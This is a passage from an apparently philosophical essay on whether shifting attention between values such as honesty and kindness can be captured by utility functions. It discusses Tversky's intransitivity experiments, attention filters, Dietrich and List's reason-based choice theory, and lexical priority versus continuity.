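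This is a demanding condition, and comparing one criterion at a time seems a natural way to choose. Tversky points out that judging which of two candidates is more intelligent, and by how much, is much simpler than judging the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability. Someone who values honesty and kindness may well weigh gaps linearly, but the definition of an attention-based value doesn't require her to.

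### Criteria applied in order

The rule for pairs doesn't determine which letter the writer sends when all three are available. One natural extension comes from Manzini and Mariotti, who study people who apply a fixed sequence of criteria, using each to remove inferior options. The writer would first remove any letter that another beats by at least 2 points on honesty, then send the kindest of those left. With all three available, she removes Gentle because Blunt beats it by that margin, then sends Balanced because it is kinder than Blunt. If she tears up Blunt, Gentle is no longer removed, and she sends it because it is kinder than Balanced.

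She wouldn't send Blunt in either case, but removing it changes which letter she sends. This is menu dependence, which a single ranking rules out. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2004), an earlier version of Manzini and Mariotti's work, notes that choice by successive criteria allows some menu dependence. Each of the writer's criteria is orderly on its own, since kindness ranks all three letters and a 2-point gap in honesty only puts Blunt above Gentle. The menu dependence comes from combining them. Her choices still follow a definite rule. Manzini and Mariotti worked out exactly which patterns of choice two or three such criteria can produce, so an observer could test whether she follows a rule of this kind.

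In 1972 Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a theory in which the order of the criteria isn't fixed. The chooser selects a desirable feature at random, with more important features more likely to come up, and drops every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. One day the writer might first require that the letter not seriously mislead her friend, which rules out Gentle. If she then requires that it not badly hurt him, she rules out Blunt too and sends Balanced. Another day she might first require that the letter couldn't hurt him at all, which would leave only Gentle.

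If a person chose among the letters on her desk by considering features in the order they occurred to her, her choices would vary from day to day, but they wouldn't form a cycle for any given order of features. Letters that have the first feature rank above those that lack it, the next feature separates letters that are still tied, and so on. This produces a ranking because whether a letter has a feature doesn't depend on what else is on the desk. She therefore has many rankings, one for each order in which the features might occur to her.

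### Overlooked options

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that revealed preference, the practice Edelman criticizes, assumes that a person considered the options she passed over. But a shopper might never see a laptop she would prefer because it is on the second page of the search results. The paper therefore models a person as having a complete and transitive preference but picking the best of the options she pays attention to, which may not be all of them.

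Without some limit on what she might overlook, this could explain anything, since one could always say that she ignored every option except the one she chose. They add one condition. Write Γ(S) for the options she attends to on a menu S. Then Γ is an *attention filter* if

Γ(S) = Γ(S without x) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

In words, removing an option she wasn't attending to doesn't change what she attends to. This is plausible if she doesn't know the option exists. It also holds if she considers only the three cheapest suppliers, or if she works out in advance which options are worth inspecting (unless she can infer something about the options from the menu itself).

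The condition is weak, but it lets an observer infer part of her preference from choices that look inconsistent. Suppose she chooses x, but chooses something else when y is removed. If she hadn't been attending to y, she would still have considered the same options after its removal and chosen x again. So she was attending to y, and since she chose x anyway, she prefers x to y.

The writer's choices fit this model. She sends Balanced from the full menu but Gentle once Blunt is removed, so she must have noticed Blunt and must prefer Balanced to it. In each choice between two letters, she may have overlooked the one she didn't send, so any ranking with Balanced above Blunt fits her choices. For example, she might rank the letters by kindness, with Gentle first, Balanced second and Blunt last, but fail to notice Gentle whenever Blunt is on the desk.

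This explains the cycle with a single stable ranking, but it misdescribes the writer, who sees Gentle and rejects it because Blunt is so much more honest. On this explanation her honesty is a lapse of attention, and someone who believed it might remind her that she could send Gentle, which she already knows. Masatlioglu and colleagues distinguish their model from Manzini and Mariotti's, in which the chooser considers everything and eliminates options on purpose. They also prove that their model is equivalent to a weakened version of the standard consistency condition on choices, so some patterns of choice would refute it, but the writer's would not. Her choices alone therefore can't show whether attention limits the options she considers or selects the criteria she judges them by.

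One could try to avoid the problem by making no assumptions about how she chooses, as in a proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that Masatlioglu and colleagues discuss. Under this proposal, one option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, she sometimes chooses the first and never chooses the second. By this standard, Balanced is better for the writer than Blunt, and Blunt is better than Gentle. But the ranking is incomplete because the standard doesn't rank Balanced against Gentle, since she chooses Balanced from the full menu and Gentle when only those two are left. Masatlioglu and colleagues object that the proposal makes sense only when people consider all their options, but the writer does consider all of hers, so the objection doesn't apply to her.

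### The last apple

Amartya Sen gave the best-known example of menu dependence that seems reasonable. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one. Whether she prefers that apple to taking nothing therefore depends on whether there is another apple in the basket.

The guest noticed every option and was attending to whether she would leave something for the next person. This criterion can't be applied to an apple by itself, because whether an apple is the last one depends on what else is in the basket. An attention filter can fit these choices too, but only if we assume, implausibly, that she either failed to notice the only apple in the basket or forgot that she could decline when there were two.

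One can describe the outcome as "taking the last apple", which makes it a different option, though this raises difficulties of its own. The description does at least correspond to a real difference, since the next guest goes without. The case for redescribing the writer's options seems weaker, because her friend receives exactly the same letter, with the same chance of misleading him, whether or not Blunt was among the drafts she rejected. She could reply that passing over a much more honest letter is a different act from passing over a slightly more honest one. But if she attends to honesty because she doesn't want to mislead him, a fixed standard of honesty would serve that purpose better than a comparison with her other drafts, and she might adopt one if somebody showed her the cycle. The guest has no such reason to change her rule, and neither does anyone who tries not to take the largest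 slice or the best seat, because their criteria are themselves about the other options.

### Do people choose in cycles?

Tversky designed five gambles to tempt people into a cycle. Gamble *a* offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble lowered the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance by 1/24, down to gamble *e*, which offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He expected some people to choose the larger prize between neighbours, but the better chance between *a* and *e*. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and he kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each then chose 20 times between every pair over five weekly sessions.

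Since people don't always choose the same way, Tversky counted someone as preferring whichever gamble she chose more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and for five of them this was statistically significant. All the violations were in the direction he had predicted. One participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

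Tversky's other experiment is a little closer to the writer's situation. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose between college applicants described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He again selected those who showed signs of the pattern, this time 15 of them, and adjusted the profiles to the threshold each seemed to use. About 31% of the triples they judged were intransitive, close to the 30% he would expect from the threshold rule and above the 20% he would expect from transitive preferences. One student, shown his own cycles, thought he had made a mistake, but after Tversky explained the rule, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". However, the instructions had said that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might be unreliable, so the students were applying a priority they had been given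 and had an obvious reason to ignore small gaps.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), reject Tversky's measure. Their objection is that percentages can form a cycle when the person never does. Suppose the writer's mood varies, and she is equally likely to have any of these three rankings:

- Balanced, Blunt, Gentle
- Blunt, Gentle, Balanced
- Gentle, Balanced, Blunt

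She prefers Balanced to Blunt, Blunt to Gentle, and Gentle to Balanced, each two times out of three. Tversky would have counted this as a cycle, although she has a consistent ranking on each occasion. The same pattern can arise in majority voting, where it is known as Condorcet's paradox.

They propose a different test. If a person has some transitive ranking each time she chooses, then whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z. It follows that

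P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1.

The moody writer passes because she prefers Balanced to Gentle a third of the time, which is exactly the minimum. A writer who always followed the 2-point rule would fail badly, because passing would require her to prefer Balanced to Gentle every time and she never does. Tversky's participant chose *a* over *d* 45% of the time and *d* over *e* 85%, so they should have chosen *a* over *e* at least 30% of the time, but did so only 15%. This was one of the participant's six violations, but with 20 choices per pair, all six could easily be due to chance (their combined p-value is 0.34).

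Only one of Tversky's eight participants showed a statistically significant violation of the condition. Regenwetter and colleagues also applied the test to 107 other data sets that pooled the choices of many people, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 undergraduates they hadn't screened. The students chose among Tversky's gambles with the amounts updated to 2007 dollars, a second set in which every gamble had the same expected value, and a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two showed significant violations, both from the same person.

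Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's experiment and find that many individuals violate his version of transitivity in the ways that a simplified form of his model predicts. But a change of mood can also produce violations of that version, so their finding doesn't answer Regenwetter and colleagues' objection. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticizes Regenwetter and colleagues' test for assuming that people draw a ranking at random each time they choose. He contrasts this with an approach in which people have true preferences but sometimes make mistakes in reporting them. But in his own tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder, and *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern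 have failed.

On balance, people rarely seem to use a rule like the writer's when they choose between gambles, but this doesn't show that they have a single utility function. Regenwetter and colleagues' test allows a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next, provided that each ranking is transitive, and they attribute the variation to changes in the person's state of mind. Elimination by aspects would produce this kind of variation, with a new ranking whenever a different feature came to mind first. The results fit someone whose attention shifts between criteria at least as well as they fit someone with fixed preferences who makes occasional errors. Regenwetter and colleagues also acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

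The experiments are also limited as evidence about values, because nobody in them regarded a larger prize as nobler than a better chance, or would have been ashamed to prefer the other gamble. Participants had to pick one gamble each time, so they couldn't report that they found neither better. A more relevant test would ask people which criteria they consider part of living well, offer them options that differ by small steps on those criteria, as Tversky did with his gambles, and check whether their choices form a cycle. Either result is plausible, since people may be more careful with honesty than with a few cents, or may be more inclined to excuse small lapses in it.

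### Gaze and value

Other research measures attention directly, by tracking where people look. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (2010), Krajbich, Armel and Rangel asked 39 hungry people to rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then to make 100 choices between pairs of them. Participants tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last.

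Their model explains this by supposing that a person gathers noisy evidence for each snack until one is far enough ahead. While she looks at one snack, the value of the other counts for less, and the model fitted the data best when the snack she wasn't looking at counted for 30% of its rating. Suppose she rates the left snack 6 and the right snack 8. While she looks left, the evidence favours the left snack at a rate of 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.6. While she looks right, it favours the right snack at a rate of 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 6.2. If she spends two thirds of the time looking left, the left snack comes out slightly ahead on average, although she rated it lower. Pleskac (2023) uses the term "attention-induced valuation" for the general idea that attending to an option magnifies its subjective value.

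The effect is probably smaller than the model implies. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Bhatnagar and Orquin found that manipulating what people look at typically raises the chance that they choose it from 50% to only 52–54%. Part of the link between gaze and choice seems to arise because people look towards a snack once they have settled on it. In Krajbich and colleagues' data, people keep turning towards the chosen snack just after they press the key. The model also discounts the unattended snack, so the last look should matter more when both snacks have high ratings, but it doesn't. However, a long first look predicts the choice better than it would if gaze only followed decisions, so looking may have some influence too.

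In this research, the ratings stand for what a person really values, and her gaze is treated as a source of error in her choice. That makes sense for snacks, since someone who learned that she had picked the crisps only because they caught her eye might well wish she had taken the chocolate. But she was attending to an option, whereas the writer attends to a criterion. If the writer learned that she had sent Balanced only because she was attending to honesty, she wouldn't regard this as an error, because she thinks a friend should attend to honesty. She would regard it as one if she had attended to honesty only because a book about candour happened to be on her desk.

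The snack ratings may not be independent of attention either. A person might think about taste when rating a chocolate bar, but about which snack would fill her up when choosing. Her choice would contradict her rating but agree with the criterion she was using when she chose. Calling that choice a mistake would require a reason to prefer the criterion she used for the rating, and eye tracking can't provide one.

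## Can one fixed set of priorities explain rankings that shift with attention?

Someone who rates snacks by one criterion and chooses by another has two rankings, but her view of how much each criterion matters may stay the same while the criteria she has in mind change. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) makes this idea precise, and is probably the closest that formal work on choice has come to treating values as criteria people attend to.

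In this theory, every option has many properties, but only some affect a person's preferences at a given time. Dietrich and List call these her motivating reasons and write M for the set of them. They leave open what makes a property motivating. On one account they consider, a property motivates a person exactly when she focuses on it or uses it as a criterion to form her preferences, so M is the set of properties she is attending to.

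The set of motivating properties, M, can change from one occasion to the next, while a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties, stays fixed. For example, it might rank "I have enough food" together with "I am healthy" above either alone. To compare two options, one looks only at the motivating properties each has and checks which combination ranks higher.

To apply this to the writer's letters, replace her scores with two yes-or-no properties. H is that the letter names the manuscript's main fault, and K is that it spares her friend's feelings. Blunt has H, Gentle has K and Balanced has both. Suppose her weighing relation is

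{H, K} > {H} > {K} > ∅,

where ∅ is the combination with no properties in it. Her rankings are then as follows.

| She attends to | Balanced | Blunt | Gentle | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and K | {H, K} | {H} | {K} | Balanced ≻ Blunt ≻ Gentle |
| H only | {H} | {H} | ∅ | Balanced ~ Blunt ≻ Gentle |
| K only | {K} | ∅ | {K} | Balanced ~ Gentle ≻ Blunt |

When she attends to both properties, she ranks the letters as before. When she attends only to H, she doesn't care whether she sends Balanced or Blunt, because both name the fault. Blunt and Gentle swap ranks between the last two rows, although she hasn't changed her mind about which property matters more.

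### The two axioms

Dietrich and List prove that such a weighing relation exists if and only if a person's preferences meet two axioms.

1. If two options have the same motivating properties, she is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become motivating, but neither of two options has any of the new ones, her preference between those two options stays the same.

In symbols, the theorem is that both axioms hold exactly when there is a relation ≥ over combinations of properties such that, for every possible M and all options x and y,

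x ≽ y in state M exactly when {R in M : x has R} ≥ {R in M : y has R}.

The theorem assumes that she ranks the options completely and transitively in each state. It also assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate her, the set of properties they share can motivate her on its own.

The main step of the proof shows that how she ranks two combinations, S and T, doesn't depend on the state or the options. Suppose that two options show her S and T in state M, and two other options show her S and T in state M′. If she attends only to the properties that M and M′ share, all four options still show her the same combinations, so by the second axiom her preference within each pair is unchanged. By the first axiom, she is now indifferent between the two options that show her S, and between the two that show her T. She must therefore have had the same preference in both pairs.

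The second axiom is easier to doubt than the first. Dietrich and List consider a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Once he starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, he becomes more sophisticated about food and reverses his preference, although neither place serves wine. They reply that he must also have started to care about a second property, whether the food is sophisticated, which one of the restaurants does have. This is plausible for the diner, but if one can always add another property after the fact, no reversal could count against the axiom.

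### Can the priorities themselves form a cycle?

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the weighing relation is transitive. Suppose the writer prefers Blunt to Gentle when she attends to both properties, but prefers Gentle when she attends only to K or only to H. In the H case, perhaps fault-finding strikes her as pedantic when she isn't thinking about her friend's feelings. Her weighing relation then puts {H} above {K}, {K} above ∅, and ∅ above {H}, even though she meets both axioms and ranks the letters transitively in every state.

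A fourth letter, Curt, would rule this out. It calls the manuscript unreadable without explaining why, so it has neither H nor K. When she attends to both properties, she must now rank Blunt, Gentle and Curt in a single order, and the second axiom requires that order to agree with her preferences when she attends to fewer properties. Dietrich and List's second theorem generalizes this. Suppose that for every combination of properties that can occur together, some option has exactly those properties from the list. Then the two axioms hold exactly when a complete and transitive weighing relation generates her preferences.

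People rarely face such a full range of options, so whether someone has one consistent set of priorities can depend on how she would rank options she will never face.

### A utility function for each state of attention

If we give the combinations the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0, the writer has an ordinal utility function in every state.

| She attends to | Balanced | Blunt | Gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
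| H and K | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| H only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| K only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No single assignment of numbers to the letters fits all three rows, because Blunt would need a higher number than Gentle when she attends to H and a lower one when she attends to K.

Dietrich and List extend the theory to lotteries by assuming that she maximises expected utility within each state. If she also meets versions of the two axioms for lotteries, and the options are as varied as the second theorem requires, then one function W over combinations of properties gives her utilities in every state:

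u(x) in state M = W({R in M : x has R}).

For example, suppose the writer's utilities are the same as before, so W({H, K}) = 1, W({H}) = 0.6 and W({K}) = 0. Suppose also that she is indifferent between Gentle for certain and an even chance of Balanced or Curt, which makes W(∅) = −1. When she attends to both properties, she still prefers Blunt to an even chance of Balanced or Gentle. When she attends only to kindness, Blunt is worth −1 and the gamble is worth 0, so she prefers the gamble, even though the four values of W have not changed.

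They also show that she doesn't simply add up a weight for each property. Sparing her friend's feelings raises a letter's value by 1 if the letter leaves out the main fault, but only by 0.4 if the letter names the fault. Dietrich and List treat adding up weights as a special case of their general theory, which also allows a property to count for some options and against others. If the writer thought that sparing his feelings without naming the fault was mere flattery, she would put ∅ above {K} but still put {H, K} above {H}. Holism is the view that reasons can behave like this. It is hard to reconcile with the picture of reasons as fixed weights on a scale, though Tucker (2022) argues in *A Holist Balance Scale* that a scale can accommodate it.

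### Is W a utility function after all?

One possible objection is that the writer had a single utility function all along, because W assigns numbers and she maximises its expected value. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related complaint, that the theory is essentially multi-attribute utility theory under a new name, with some added flexibility. *Preference Based on Reasons* (Osherson and Weinstein 2012) describes multi-attribute utility theory as combining the utilities that a thing has on separate dimensions. Schwarz's comparison is fair as long as M stays the same, and Dietrich and List themselves say that standard rational choice theory is the special case of theirs in which M is fixed and large enough. But the added flexibility matters when someone's attention shifts, because M then changes.

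One could also redefine each option as the combination of properties the person sees in it. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives three replies to this proposal. An observer doesn't know in advance which properties a person will see in an option. She may see the same option differently on different occasions. And some properties, such as being the last apple, depend on which other options are available. The first reply concerns only what an observer can find out, so it doesn't show that the person lacks a utility function over combinations.

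A better reason not to treat W as her utility function for outcomes is that its numbers only compare options within one state of attention. They don't express a preference for being in one state over another. Suppose one of the letters misspells her friend's name, so it gets a lower number when she notices the mistake than when she doesn't. If W measured how good it is to send that letter while attending to particular properties, she would have a reason not to proofread. One can include her attention in the description of the outcome, but she would then need preferences between states of attention, which this theory doesn't supply.

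### When the menu changes what she attends to

The 2013 theory mostly takes M, the set of properties the person cares about, as given, but the 2016 version makes it depend on the context, which includes the menu and sometimes other circumstances, such as background music. A *motivational salience function* assigns an M to each context. The weighing relation becomes a "fundamental preference relation" over bundles of properties. Dietrich and List also require that if M differs between two contexts, the contexts differ in some property, so one can't explain an awkward choice just by saying that the person's attention wandered.

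This version can reproduce the writer's earlier cycle, in which she ignored small differences in honesty. H and K are too coarse for this, because Balanced has both and so never ranks below Gentle. We can instead use her original scores as the properties, such as "scores 3 for honesty". When two letters are at least 2 points apart in honesty, only their honesty scores motivate her, and otherwise only their kindness scores do. She always ranks a higher score above a lower one, so her priorities contain no cycle. Her choices still form a cycle because the properties that motivate her depend on which two letters she is comparing.

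Context can also matter without shifting attention. Dietrich and List's Polite Pauline, a version of Sen's dinner guest, always attends to politeness and size, but what counts as polite depends on the basket. Weak-willed William behaves like her until he smells chocolate, which makes him forget about politeness and take the biggest fruit. Dietrich and List suggest that shifts like William's often reflect bounded rationality, while attention to context, like Pauline's, is often sophisticated. They don't claim that this always holds, and some shifts in attention may be justified. For example, a writer who learned that her friend was in mourning might rightly attend more to his feelings and less to the second chapter.

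Dietrich and List prove that any choices explained by shifting attention can also be explained with constant attention, so choices alone can't establish that a person's attention shifts. Their example is Chocoholic Coco, who takes any fruit when there is no chocolate in the basket, but the biggest fruit when there is. He may notice size only when chocolate makes him hungry, or he may always notice both size and whether there is chocolate, but care about size only when there is. The two explanations can lead to different predictions about choices he hasn't yet made.

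The theory must also limit which properties it uses. If "being Gentle on a menu without Blunt" counts as a property, some weighing relation will fit any pattern of choice. Dietrich and List reply that all scientific theories rely on auxiliary assumptions, and that ordinary utility theory has the same problem, since it can fit any choices if one describes the options finely enough. They would allow only properties that could plausibly matter to the person, and would use verbal reports and neurophysiological data as well as choices to decide among explanations. They think people may be better at reporting which properties they care about than what makes them care. If so, interviews like those Klingefjord and colleagues conducted could help identify M.

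### Does the theory capture strong evaluation?

The properties in M include a person's values and anything else that motivates her. In the restaurant example, M contains both "is open" and "allows for intimacy", and the theory doesn't single out the second as a value. M can also contain properties that appeal to motives a person rejects, such as "won't make him angry" if the writer fears her friend's temper.

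Dietrich and List can represent part of this conflict because they distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons, which bear on what a person ought to prefer. If we replace M with N, the set of her normative reasons, the same mathematics gives the ranking she ought to have. The writer's fear might belong to M but not to N. Dietrich and List can also describe someone who attends to the right properties but weighs them wrongly. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) uses the same two components to represent moral theories. Two such theories can agree on which acts are right but disagree on what makes them right, which the paper calls the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content".

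But Dietrich and List leave it to a background moral theory to determine what belongs in N. A strong evaluator has her own view of what ought to motivate her, and she may be wrong. One could add a third set for the properties she thinks ought to motivate her, but the axioms wouldn't connect it to M. Dietrich and List do allow that she can influence which reasons move her by reflecting on them.

The theory also doesn't distinguish properties that a person attends to for their own sake from those she attends to for their results. The difference may still affect how M changes. Edelman's employee with the strict boss would probably stop attending to precision if he got a more relaxed one. The writer might go on attending to honesty even if her friend could never find out she had misled him. That would be evidence, but not proof, that she attends to honesty for its own sake, because a person could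 also keep attending to something out of habit.

Dietrich and List's theory can record a change in motivation that a utility function does not, as Taylor's man with the cake shows. If refusing the cake has both properties, dignity and health, and eating it has neither, he can keep ranking refusing above eating while M changes from one property to the other.

A weighing relation can't fully represent what Taylor thinks the man has lost, because it would rank dignity above health just as it ranks a big apple above a small one. Dietrich and List allow two interpretations of that ranking. It may express judgements about which combinations of properties are better, or it may only describe what the person is disposed to prefer. Taylor needs something like the first interpretation, because on the second even a simple weigher has a weighing relation.

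## Can a value be higher than another and still be traded against it?

Taylor's man with the cake not only wants dignity more than comfort but also thinks it is higher. An obvious way to represent "higher" in a theory of choice is *lexical priority*, in which options are compared on one criterion first and the next matters only if they tie. Someone who held honesty higher than kindness in this sense would never give up any honesty for any amount of kindness. She would violate continuity, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that some odds can offset any difference, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function could represent her preferences.

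Taylor's "The Diversity of Goods", in the collection by Sen and Williams, gives this reading some support. He says integrity, charity and liberation are incommensurable with goals such as wealth, comfort and other people's approval, and that people who hold to them ought to be ready to sacrifice lesser goods for them. But he writes of sacrificing only "some of these lesser goods", which a person who just gave integrity a large weight would also do. He also thinks higher goods conflict. For example, citizens of Western democracies regard self-government as a higher form of life than living under an enlightened despot, but the sense of community it requires may threaten the rights of minorities. If people hold both self-government and those rights to be higher goods, the two can't each have lexical priority over the other.

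Taylor's test for a higher goal is what we think of someone who doesn't care about it. Nobody blames a person for having no interest in wealth, but those who value integrity think that a person who cares nothing for it is coarse or cowardly. He also applies the test outside morality, to someone who hears nothing more in Mozart than in his humdrum contemporaries. The test doesn't determine how much of a lower good would justify giving up some of a higher one, so you can think Mozart incomparably greater than Boieldieu and still leave a Mozart concert early to catch the last train.

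### When honesty always comes first

Suppose the writer does give honesty lexical priority over kindness. She would then send Blunt, so suppose also that she has torn it up and written Warm, a kinder version of Balanced.

| Letter | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 2 | 3 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 |
| Gentle | 1 | 3 |

She also needs a rule for choosing between lotteries. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected honesty, and compares expected kindness only when expected honesty is tied.

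She prefers Warm to Balanced because it is just as honest and kinder, and Balanced to Gentle because it is more honest. Now suppose she can either paste Balanced into her email or ask the program to attach Warm, which it does with probability p. Otherwise it attaches Gentle. The expected honesty of using the program is

2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p,

which is below 2 whenever p is below 1. She therefore pastes Balanced, even if the program attaches the wrong letter only once in a billion emails. Continuity requires some mixture of Warm and Gentle to beat Balanced, but none does.

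An expected-utility function can't reproduce this. If Warm has a higher number than Balanced, and Balanced a higher one than Gentle, the mixture's average approaches Warm's number as p approaches 1, so it must pass Balanced's before then. With the numbers 1, 0.9 and 0, for example, it does so at p = 0.9. Moving Balanced's number closer to Warm's only raises the p at which this happens.

The writer meets the other three conditions. She can compare the expected scores of any two lotteries, and her ranking has no loops. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, shrinks the differences between their expected scores but doesn't reverse them, so independence holds.

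The problem arises only because of chance. If she controlled which letter went out, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would represent her ranking, and so would a weighted total such as ten times honesty plus kindness. With whole-number scores from 1 to 3, this total reproduces the lexical ranking of every possible letter, because each point of honesty adds 10 and kindness can make up at most 2. It gives Warm 23, Balanced 22 and Gentle 13. For lotteries, however, maximizing its expected value means using the program whenever the chance of Gentle is below 1 in 10. Her choices between letters therefore can't show whether honesty has lexical priority or just a large weight.

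### Utilities without continuity

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that a lexical ordering of all pairs of real-number scores has no utility function, even when no chance is involved. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short version of the proof, which goes as follows for honesty and kindness.

1. Suppose a utility function u exists. At each level of honesty a, a letter with kindness 2 beats one with kindness 1, so u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). There is an interval of numbers between them.
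2. If b is a higher level of honesty than a, then even (b, 1) beats (a, 2). The interval for b therefore lies entirely above the interval for a.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, each contains a different one. There would then be at least as many fractions as levels of honesty.
4. But one can put all the fractions in a list, and one can't do this with the real numbers. So u doesn't exist.

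This proof needs honesty to vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to the writer's letters, which have only three honesty scores. Dean also proves that a utility function always exists when one can list the options. But the first proof does apply to the writer's lotteries, because probability varies continuously. For every probability p, she prefers a chance p of Warm to the same chance of Balanced, with Gentle otherwise in both cases, and she prefers any lottery with a higher p to any with a lower one. Each p therefore gives an interval, and the rest of the proof is the same. So no rule, averaging or otherwise, can assign real numbers to her lotteries in a way that preserves her ranking.

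Melvin Hausner showed in the same year that a person who meets the other conditions but not continuity has a ranked list of utilities instead of a single one. She compares two lotteries by the expected value of the first utility and turns to the next only in a tie. The writer's utilities for Warm, Balanced and Gentle are (2, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 3). A mixture that gives Warm with probability p and Gentle otherwise gets (1 + p, 3), which ranks below Balanced whenever p is less than 1 because its first number is lower. In general, the list may be infinitely long.

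*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives this result more simply and explains where the levels come from. It sorts the gaps between options into classes. Roughly, two gaps belong to the same class if a small enough chance of the larger one no longer outweighs the smaller. For the writer, the gap between Balanced and Gentle belongs to a higher class than the gap between Warm and Balanced, because any chance of falling to Gentle outweighs the extra kindness of Warm. Her preferences determine the levels, so nobody has to decide in advance which values are higher. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove that a representation by several functions still exists even if the person can't rank every pair of lotteries.

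One can also return to a single number by using a larger number system, an approach that *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* traces to Hausner and Robert Thrall. Each letter gets its honesty score plus ε times its kindness score, where ε is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. Balanced then gets 2 + 2ε, and a mixture of Warm and Gentle gets (1 + p) + 3ε, which is lower for every real p below 1. So the claim that lexical values have no utility function is true only if utilities must be real numbers. But the larger system doesn't give economists a usable exchange rate between the two values, because a point of honesty is worth 1/ε points of kindness, which is infinite.

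### The argument from small risks

Hardly anyone would refuse to send a kinder letter because of a one-in-a-billion chance of an email error, or refuse to cross a road for ten dollars because of the small risk of being hit. *The Archimedean axiom* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, summarizes continuity as ruling out a lexical preference for certainty. People who say honesty is higher than convenience also send emails without proofreading them, though any of those emails might contain a misleading sentence.

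If such people do have utility functions, the risks they accept limit the weights. Suppose the writer gives honesty a weight of w and kindness a weight of 1. If the program has a chance q of sending Gentle, she loses qw in honesty and gains 1 in kindness by using it, so she uses it when q is below 1/w. If she would accept a chance of 1 in 1,000, w must be below 1,000. Any weight above 2 is enough for honesty to decide every choice between letters whose honesty scores differ. She could therefore put honesty first whenever she chose between letters and still have an ordinary utility function.

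Lexical priority also has the awkward consequence that the writer could hardly ever act on the lower value. Kindness counts only when expected honesty is exactly tied, which almost never happens, because another minute of proofreading would nearly always change the chance of misleading her friend a little. She would keep checking her letter for honesty and never get to kindness, even though she thinks attending to kindness is part of being a friend. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay from the online rationality community, suggests a way to accept this result. It interprets indifference as not caring enough to give up any chance of something important. On this interpretation, a utility function for honesty alone would guide nearly all the writer's choices and treat Warm and Balanced as tied.

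A defender of lexical priority could reply that people who take small risks with a higher value are being careless. Behaviour is not conclusive evidence of what people value. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, point out that someone who learns that she has violated one of her values may regret the action and keep the value. But it would be odd to regret having crossed a quiet road to pick up a large cheque, even after thinking about the risk. A defender could also reply that higher values are at stake on both sides, since a writer who never stopped proofreading her letter would never answer her friend. This is a good reply in the case of the letter but a poor one in the case of the cheque, unless money always serves some higher purpose.

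I doubt that people treat risking a base act differently from risking a bad result, though it may seem that the writer could accept a small chance that her friend ends up misled but not a small chance that she lies to him. She might go to a colleague's party knowing that he could ask about his novel and that she could lose her nerve and praise it. She would be ashamed of lying, but she doesn't stay at home to rule it out.

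### Higher without lexical priority

Honesty could still be higher in some other sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two such senses, both proposed by the philosopher James Griffin. One value *trumps* another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. *Discontinuity* is weaker and requires only that enough of the first value is worth more than any amount of the second. Simon Knutsson defends a similar view about bad things, for example that torture is worse than any amount of mild discomfort.

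The usual objection to such views is a sequence argument. The sequence starts with torture. Each step makes the pain slightly milder but far longer, which seems worse overall, and the last step is a very long period of mild discomfort. If "worse than" is transitive, that discomfort is worse than the torture. Anyone who denies this has to say that at some step a slight reduction in pain matters more than any increase in its length.

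Griffin's relations concern amounts, whereas continuity concerns chances, and a person can refuse to give up a higher value for any amount of a lower one yet accept a small risk to it. Suppose that, for one person, extra kindness adds less and less utility, and never more than 1 in total, while a serious deception subtracts 2. No amount of kindness could then make up for a deception that is sure to happen. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of deception lowers expected utility by only 0.002, which a little kindness easily outweighs. This person can sincerely say that nothing would compensate for deceiving her friend, and she still has a utility function.

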